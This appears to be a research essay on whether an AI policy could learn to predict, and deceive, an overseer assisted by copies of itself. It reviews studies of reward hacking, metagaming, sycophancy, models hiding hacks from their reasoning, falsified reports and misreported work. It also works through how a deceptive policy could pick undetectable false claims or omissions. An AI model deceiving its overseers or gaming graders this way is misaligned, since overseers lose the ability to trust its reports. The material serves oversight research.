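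Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting its own sycophancy either. Binder and colleagues tested whether each model could predict if Llama would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. I find this the most relevant result in the paper, because a policy could exploit an assistant that gives way when questioned. Binder and colleagues also tried a task closer to predicting a team, in which a model had to coordinate with itself, and found no clear improvement from the training.

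### The dispute over privileged access

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions how to interpret the gap between how well a model predicts itself and how well another model predicts it. Two models that learned from different data may predict each other poorly simply because they differ. The study tested models without fine-tuning, asking them to judge matters such as whether a sentence was grammatical. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, a model's judgments did not track its own probabilities for the sentences any better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

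*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar objection, that models are better at predicting models that are more similar to them, and that a model is most similar to itself. The paper argues that models do predict themselves better, because they have access to the abstractions they have learned, but that this doesn't show awareness of their own thinking.

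*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model was trained on claims about its own behaviour and, separately, on claims about the other's. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. However, Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, lists several studies from 2025 and 2026 that found that a model's access to itself gives it an advantage. In one of them, models explained their own internal workings better than more capable models could. The survey, from October 2026, calls the evidence mixed.

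Whether a model predicts itself through privileged access or through similarity matters little for oversight. Either could help a policy predict its copies, since nothing is more similar to a policy than a copy of it. If outsiders can learn to predict a model equally well, that weakens the claim that prediction requires simulation, because an outsider has no copy to simulate. It would also help developers, who could then train a separate model to predict the policy. But all these studies test one model answering alone, and most test short answers.

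### Predicting a model from how other models behave

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and measured how often they actually did. The study covered nine evaluations and twelve models, counting three twice, with and without reasoning. It scored predictions mainly by correlation, where 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour and 0 means they are unrelated.

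| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models could therefore predict to some extent how AI assistants behave, but they showed little ability to predict how they themselves differed. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour, the predictions matched the model's own behaviour only slightly better than they matched the other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

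Like most work on self-prediction, this research is about single models. It measures how often a model does something across many cases, but a policy needs to know more than that to choose one particular lie. Still, the last row of the table is good evidence for the second position. An average of what other models had done predicted a model's behaviour moderately well, without any simulation. On questions about reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, the correlation was 0.89. But it was −0.09 on one evaluation of agents carrying out longer tasks, where models differed more from each other. Whether a policy can predict its copies this way may therefore depend on how much their mistakes resemble those of other models.

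The models' predictions about themselves were also too favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted a rate for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general, when working from a description. A policy that used predictions about itself to judge which flaws its copies would miss would probably expect them to catch more than they do, and so would not tell some lies that would have worked. For the same reason, developers learn little from a policy's reassuring answer about how it would behave.

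Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models got better at predicting themselves on the kinds of question they had trained on, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they behaved before it. A similar problem arises in distillation, when a policy learns to imitate an overseer assisted by the previous round's copies.

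### Predicting many runs from one

A policy can also judge its own answer once and use the result to predict what its copies will say. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) studied a version of this in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*. They trained a second model, the *forecaster*, to estimate from a single run how likely a model was to give the same answer if it attempted the question again. The obvious method would be to run the model many more times.

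1. They ran the target model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, ten times on each question.
2. For each run, they recorded what fraction of the others reached the same answer.
3. They started the forecaster from a copy of the target's own parameters.
4. They trained it to read one run, including the reasoning, and to output that fraction in one pass, without writing any reasoning itself.

The forecaster was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs, and used less than one ten-thousandth of their estimated computation. It did much worse if it started from randomised parameters or could not see the reasoning. A policy already has the target's parameters, so it can start from them. But Levy and colleagues' comparison with randomised parameters doesn't show how well the forecaster would have done if it had started from another trained model's parameters.

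This is close to what a policy would need to predict a single copy. It could judge its own false answer once, using up to C of compute, and then estimate how often other copies would agree, using very little more. If the copies worked separately and then voted, the policy could use that estimate directly in the majority calculation from the last section. Levy and colleagues did not test teams, and copies that talk to each other might reach a different result. The questions covered only mathematical word problems, claims based on Wikipedia and logic puzzles.

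A second forecaster predicted, for each part of a question, how much less often the target would give the same answer without that part. A deceptive policy could use these predictions to decide what to leave out. In the cooling example, it could predict whether the copies would still approve the design if the report omitted the one simulation that showed overheating. An overseer could use the same method to find out which pages a copy's approval depended on, and then check those pages itself.

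More capable models may also be easier to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a model's choices to infer how likely it thinks something is, then predicts its choices in new cases, such as whether it will accept a bet at given odds. Weaker models followed their inferred beliefs only loosely. Stronger models came closer to switching choices at a fixed level of belief, and predictions about them held up better in subject areas not used to fit the method.

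The first position depends on the overseer's deliberation growing along with the policy, so that it always takes too much compute to simulate. But if the copies also become more consistent as they grow, a policy may be able to predict them without simulation, even though each one thinks for longer. The study tested individual models making simple decisions, so this is only suggestive.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

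The experiments that bear most directly on a team of copies measure whether models go wrong together. Raw agreement is a misleading measure, because accurate models agree a lot anyway. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of them. If they actually agree on 91%, they have covered half the distance between 82% and complete agreement, so a simple chance-adjusted score is 0.5. When the first model is wrong, the second is then wrong 55% of the time, instead of the 10% that independence would give. In the model behind the last section's table of trial judgments, this score is the same thing as the share of items that the copies judge alike.

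*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a more elaborate measure of this kind, based on how much models' mistakes overlap, and found that different models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This similarity makes extra assistants less useful to an overseer and their errors easier for a policy to predict.

The 2026 imitation test contains a small example of this. When not asked to imitate, GPT-5.4 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4o on about 23% of the questions that GPT-4o got wrong. The figure for Sonnet 4, from a different company, was about 9%. Copies share all their parameters, so they presumably share more mistakes than two different models from the same company, though random sampling still makes them differ on some questions.

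The estimate mentioned earlier, that ten AI judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. If all ten judges are equally correlated, with correlation ρ, the standard formula is

10 / (1 + 9ρ) = 3.5,

which gives ρ of about 0.2. If five copies judged 20% of items alike and each missed one flaw in five, a false answer that had passed three of the policy's own trial judgments would get past the overseer 87% of the time. That is just under the 90% that the policy in the earlier example needed, and a fourth trial judgment would take it to 97%. This is only an illustration. Copies may be more correlated than the judges in that estimate, and the calculation has no human in it.

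### Judges that favour their own work

A policy can also benefit if its copies are biased towards its work, even when it can't tell which flaws they will miss. *Great Models Think Alike* found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output than less capable ones, and sometimes more so.

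Garg found a much weaker effect with stories. Judges trained to have different characters scored identical stories differently, but favoured stories by their own character or model family only slightly. The differences in scoring may matter more than the favouritism for a team of copies, because five copies with the same character will share the same bias, and averaging their scores won't remove it.

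These studies tested judges one at a time. A judge's bias towards all of a policy's work can raise the chance that each lie is accepted, though it doesn't help the policy pick out the lies that will succeed. For example, the bias could raise a false answer's chance of acceptance from 85% to 92%, putting it above a 90% threshold. The policy could learn of this bias from its average scores, without predicting any particular verdict.

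Such a bias does more harm when the policy's work is flawed, as it often still is on realistic tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a copy favoured its own model's work on a realistic task, it might recommend the policy's cooling design over an engineer's better one, even if no one had planned to deceive.

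*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, which included the kind of mistake that such a judge might let through. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A copy that made the same assumption about the token limit would probably have accepted the finding.

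Epoch's staff did not accept the models' work as it stood, so a model that expected them to would have been wrong. Their judgments are the best evidence here about the human member of the team, although Epoch was measuring the quality of the work and did not ask the models to predict its graders. But the graders were experts in what they were judging. A human who knows little about cooling systems, and who has just read five favourable reviews by copies of the model, may be much easier to predict.

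## Whether training against an assisted overseer produces a policy that models it

A policy may be able to predict its overseer without using the prediction. GPT-5.4 reproduced some of GPT-4o's mistakes when a researcher asked it to, but that ability doesn't help a model that is just answering questions. Training makes a policy use its predictions only if doing so earns more reward than the alternatives.

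Suppose a policy often faces tasks it can't complete. It earns 1 if it falsely claims success and the overseer accepts the claim, 0 if the overseer rejects it, and 0.5 for admitting failure. Let q be the share of false claims the overseer would accept. A policy that always claims success earns q on average, and one that always admits failure earns 0.5. A policy that predicts the overseer perfectly claims success only when the overseer will accept the claim, and earns q + (1 − q) × 0.5 on average.

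| Share of false claims the overseer misses | Always claim success | Always admit failure | Predict the verdict | Advantage of predicting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The last column compares prediction with the better of the two simple rules. Always claiming success does almost as well as prediction when the overseer misses nearly everything, and honesty does almost as well when the overseer misses almost nothing. Prediction has the largest advantage between these extremes, when the overseer's miss rate equals the reward for honesty. If prediction takes extra time, a penalty on computation time could cancel the smaller advantages.

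Assistance from copies could therefore push training toward or away from a policy that models the overseer. If the copies reduce the miss rate from 90% to 50%, false claims earn less reward, but the advantage of predicting the overseer is five times as large as before. If they reduce it to 10%, that advantage is small again.

### Learning to please without predicting anyone

Training a model on human approval can make it more persuasive without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers under time limits, before and after the model was trained on human feedback. After training, people accepted wrong answers more often, although the model had not improved at the tasks.

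In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it flattered users so strongly. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post highly critical of the company, traces the model's sycophancy to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Neither case requires a model of the overseer. If most users like praise, a policy that praises everyone scores higher on average, and training can amplify that habit in the way Shapira and colleagues described.

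Models also misreport their own work without any visible plan to deceive. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that the reasoning before a misleading report often contains only a remark that it is time to summarise the work. Across many models, those that cheated more on long tasks also more often made up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that does not exist. This could reflect a general habit of producing plausible text, which training would strengthen whenever a grader failed to notice that the text was false. But the correlation might have another cause, such as the developers' priorities. A model can also act on a forecast of the grader's response without writing it down.

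### Reasoning about how the work is graded

The written reasoning of some models provides more direct evidence of an explicit model of the overseer. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario that the model is in. For example, a model given a programming task might consider whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer.

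Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model mentioned that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though this stage of training contained no alignment tests. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on tests of both alignment and capability. In at least one environment it rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

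Over the same period, the model did not get significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked afterwards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya take this as a sign that the model's propensity to think about evaluation had changed, but not its ability to recognise an evaluation. Training can therefore encourage a model to use an ability it already has. If the same happens with an assisted overseer, measuring before training how well a policy can predict the overseer's verdicts will not show how often it will use those predictions afterwards.

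The reasoning also depended on what the model stood to gain. In one version of an environment, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its deployment. Mentions of being evaluated rose significantly over training in that version, but not in one where a *low* score would prevent deployment.

The model's picture of its overseer was often poor. In a transcript that OpenAI published, a model has to say whether a medical exam question is part of a process by which developers oversee its behaviour. The model tries to work out which label the test's creators marked as correct. It tries to recall datasets that might contain the question, says that it can't, and repeatedly switches between yes and no. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite such a case as one where the model got the answer wrong. So a model can spend a lot of computation modelling its grader and still be unable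 to predict a one-word verdict.

Metagaming did not reliably change what the model did, either. In one environment, the model fills in a survey about its own wishes and then has to give a safety board a copy. As training went on, it reasoned about more and more possible forms of oversight, but the rate at which it falsified the copy fluctuated and ended close to where it started.

Later alignment training had mixed effects. In one environment, where the model has to record readings that exceed a legal limit, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a programming task that is impossible to complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the environment where a high score prevents deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the large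 drop in the first environment occurred because the model learned to behave well for good reasons or because it learned not to write its metagaming down.

In real use, metagaming that people could confirm by reading the model's reasoning was rare. It appeared in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled model turns in ChatGPT. The samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable.

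Some of this reasoning is about whether anyone will look. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a late version of the model read a warning that a human would review its response. It still sometimes gamed the task, often after concluding that the warning was a bluff. An overseer assisted by copies could review far more responses than a human alone, so the policy would have less reason to doubt that anyone will review its response, but this would not affect what it expects the review to find.

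### Whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader

What a model writes about its grader may be only weakly related to how it behaves. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this connection in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and measuring how its behaviour changed. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

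They could not simply tell the model what the grader wanted, because models can be suspicious of claims in their prompts. So they changed its beliefs by further training:

1. They wrote fictional articles, papers and textbook passages in which the grader prefers one style of programming and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents.
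3. They trained a second copy on matching documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

The *grader gap* is the difference between the two rates. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points. A fixed habit of using the style would give a gap of zero, because both copies would use it equally often. A model that sided with OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap.

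Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of o3 saved during training, again before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training progressed, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The model therefore became more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Each version of the model had two copies, one that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and one that had learned that it rewards honesty. The copies of an early version differed little in how honestly they behaved, but the copies of a late version differed a lot. A second honesty test gave the same result.

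To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used it on models whose dispositions they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. The trained model's grader gap on one programming style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model that Redwood had trained in the same way changed much less, which matched Redwood's own view of how well the training had worked. Three other models had each been trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it had been trained to please.

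This is better evidence than metagaming that training can make a policy act on a model of its grader, since it doesn't rely on what the policy writes. But that model can be very simple, because a policy can cater to the grader knowing only that it favors one programming style. A deceptive policy would need to know which false claims a human assisted by five copies of it will miss, and the experiment did not test that. The graders in the fictional documents on programming style were also automated and had no assistants.

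### Gemini 4 Argon and other recent models

Google's newer models also provide some evidence, though it is less detailed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in rare cases during training, the model tried to game its grading. Doing so deliberately requires at least some notion that a grader exists. But a learned habit that happens to exploit the grader could look the same from outside, and rare attempts don't show that the model could predict which would succeed.

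Google also examined a smaller training run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report as finding that wording associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacks stayed roughly constant.

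This model could have learned its behaviour without working out what its overseer could see, or having any model of an overseer. If training penalises certain words, those words become rarer, just as answers become shorter if training penalises length. The result still shows that reasoning with no mention of a grader is weak evidence that a policy isn't modelling one, at least if developers have trained on that reasoning.

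Accounts of the newest models differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Both could be true, since a model that pursues high ratings may cheat less if it predicts that the grader will notice.

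### What assistance changes

Experiments with assisted judges have mostly measured whether the judge becomes more accurate or the policy cheats less. When Kenton and colleagues trained a single model as both author and critic, it hacked its reward less. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, an auditor whose rewards changed during training halved the rate at which the solver submitted wrong programs. The policy in either experiment may have learned to solve more problems honestly, or to avoid cheating where it expected the checker to catch it.

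In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges were wrong 58.7% of the time before reading a debate between two copies of a model, and 42.4% of the time afterwards. If these were the shares of false claims that an overseer misses, and honesty earned 0.5 as in the table above, the advantage of predicting the overseer would be about 0.21 both before and after the debate. The debates would greatly reduce the reward for habitually making false claims, but would leave the incentive to predict the overseer almost unchanged.

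Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They had language models play four games, in which a *Guard* represents the overseer and a *Houdini* tries to defeat it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, a judge reads two debaters' arguments and decides which side is right.
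- In Backdoor Code, an auditor checks a program for a hidden malicious function.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a company and another plays its monitor, while a third narrates and decides the outcome.

From the results, Engels and colleagues calculated *Elo* scores, the kind of rating that chess players have. Each model received one score as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H. The Guard's chance of winning is then

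1 / (1 + 10ˣ), where x = (E_H − E_G)/400.

A Guard with the same score as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. The 50% follows from how the scores are defined and isn't a finding about oversight. Two models equally capable in general can have very different scores in a particular game, because some games favour the Guard.

Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with a general measure of each model's ability. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning over the judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers' scores rose more with ability than auditors' scores did, because more capable attackers more often produced a working backdoor, not because their working backdoors were harder to notice. Nobody had trained the models to fool these judges, so the results suggest that greater general ability doesn't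 by itself make a model better at fooling them. The results don't show what training against a judge would do.

In the paper's best-known figures, oversight across a gap of 400 points in *general* ability succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, and less often for stronger systems. These figures come from applying a theory of *nested* oversight to the fitted scores. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every step has to succeed.

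Dividing oversight into more steps can raise or lower the chance of success. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either score. If the Guard oversees a system 400 points more capable than itself in a single step, it succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds about 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%.

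Copies of the policy would remove the gap in general ability, since they are as capable as the policy. But nested oversight depends on each overseer being trustworthy before it oversees the next system, and copies of a policy are no more trustworthy than the policy itself. The four games also provide little evidence about several Guards helping a human, because only Mafia had more than one Guard and none of the games included a human.

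### How good the copies are at judging research

Copies help an overseer only as much as their judgment allows, and on some tasks their judgment is poor. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Holding these discussions and keeping only the judgments researchers were strongly confident in raised the estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, and researchers agree with the labels on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time.

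The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and most others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each figure could be off by about 10 points. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5's agreement rose to 69%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

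Copies of a model are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If they did, and each was right 60% of the time, the majority of five would be right 68% of the time, and the majority of 13 would match the researchers' 77%. But Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. The copies and the policy would share this bias, and the policy could learn to write proposals that appeal to it.

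This may underestimate what copies can do. In the comments under *TASTE*, one reader objected that Fable 5 used very few tokens and could not search the web, and that the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal. Another asked what would happen if several AI agents debated the proposals. Discussion helped the researchers, partly by revealing that someone had misread a proposal, and it might help copies in the same way.

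The wording of a judge's prompt can greatly change its verdicts. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, the older open model Llama 3.3 70B recognised all the proposals experts had rated as sound, but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but recognised only 74.4% of the sound ones.

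A policy trained against the lenient judge could submit anything, because almost everything would pass. The stricter judge misses 44% of unsound proposals, compared with 95% for the lenient judge, so a policy gains more by learning which ones will pass. With the rewards in the first table, the advantage of predicting the verdict rises from 0.03 to 0.22.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies trained the same policy against both an unassisted and an assisted judge and then measured how well it could predict each. Such an experiment would start with one model and train two versions of it on the same tasks, with the same rewards for acceptance and rejection. The same judge would work alone for one version and consult copies of the policy for the other, and the researchers would update those copies as training went on.

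Throughout training, both versions would forecast both judges' verdicts on a fixed set of answers, including many false ones, without the judges seeing the forecasts. The researchers would also train a third version on the correct answers, with no judge, to measure how much forecasting improves just because the model becomes more capable. Since a policy might give poor forecasts on purpose, they could also train a separate forecaster from each version's parameters, as Levy and colleagues did for repeated runs of a single model.

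Accurate forecasts would show only that the policy can predict its judge. To find out whether it uses those predictions, the researchers could change its beliefs about what each judge notices, as Højmark and colleagues did with preferences, and see whether it makes different false claims. The most informative cases would be false answers that the judge accepted even after the copies had examined them. If the version trained against the assisted judge became better than the others at identifying these answers, and used that ability to choose its false claims, then training would have produced a policy that models its overseer even when copies assist the overseer.
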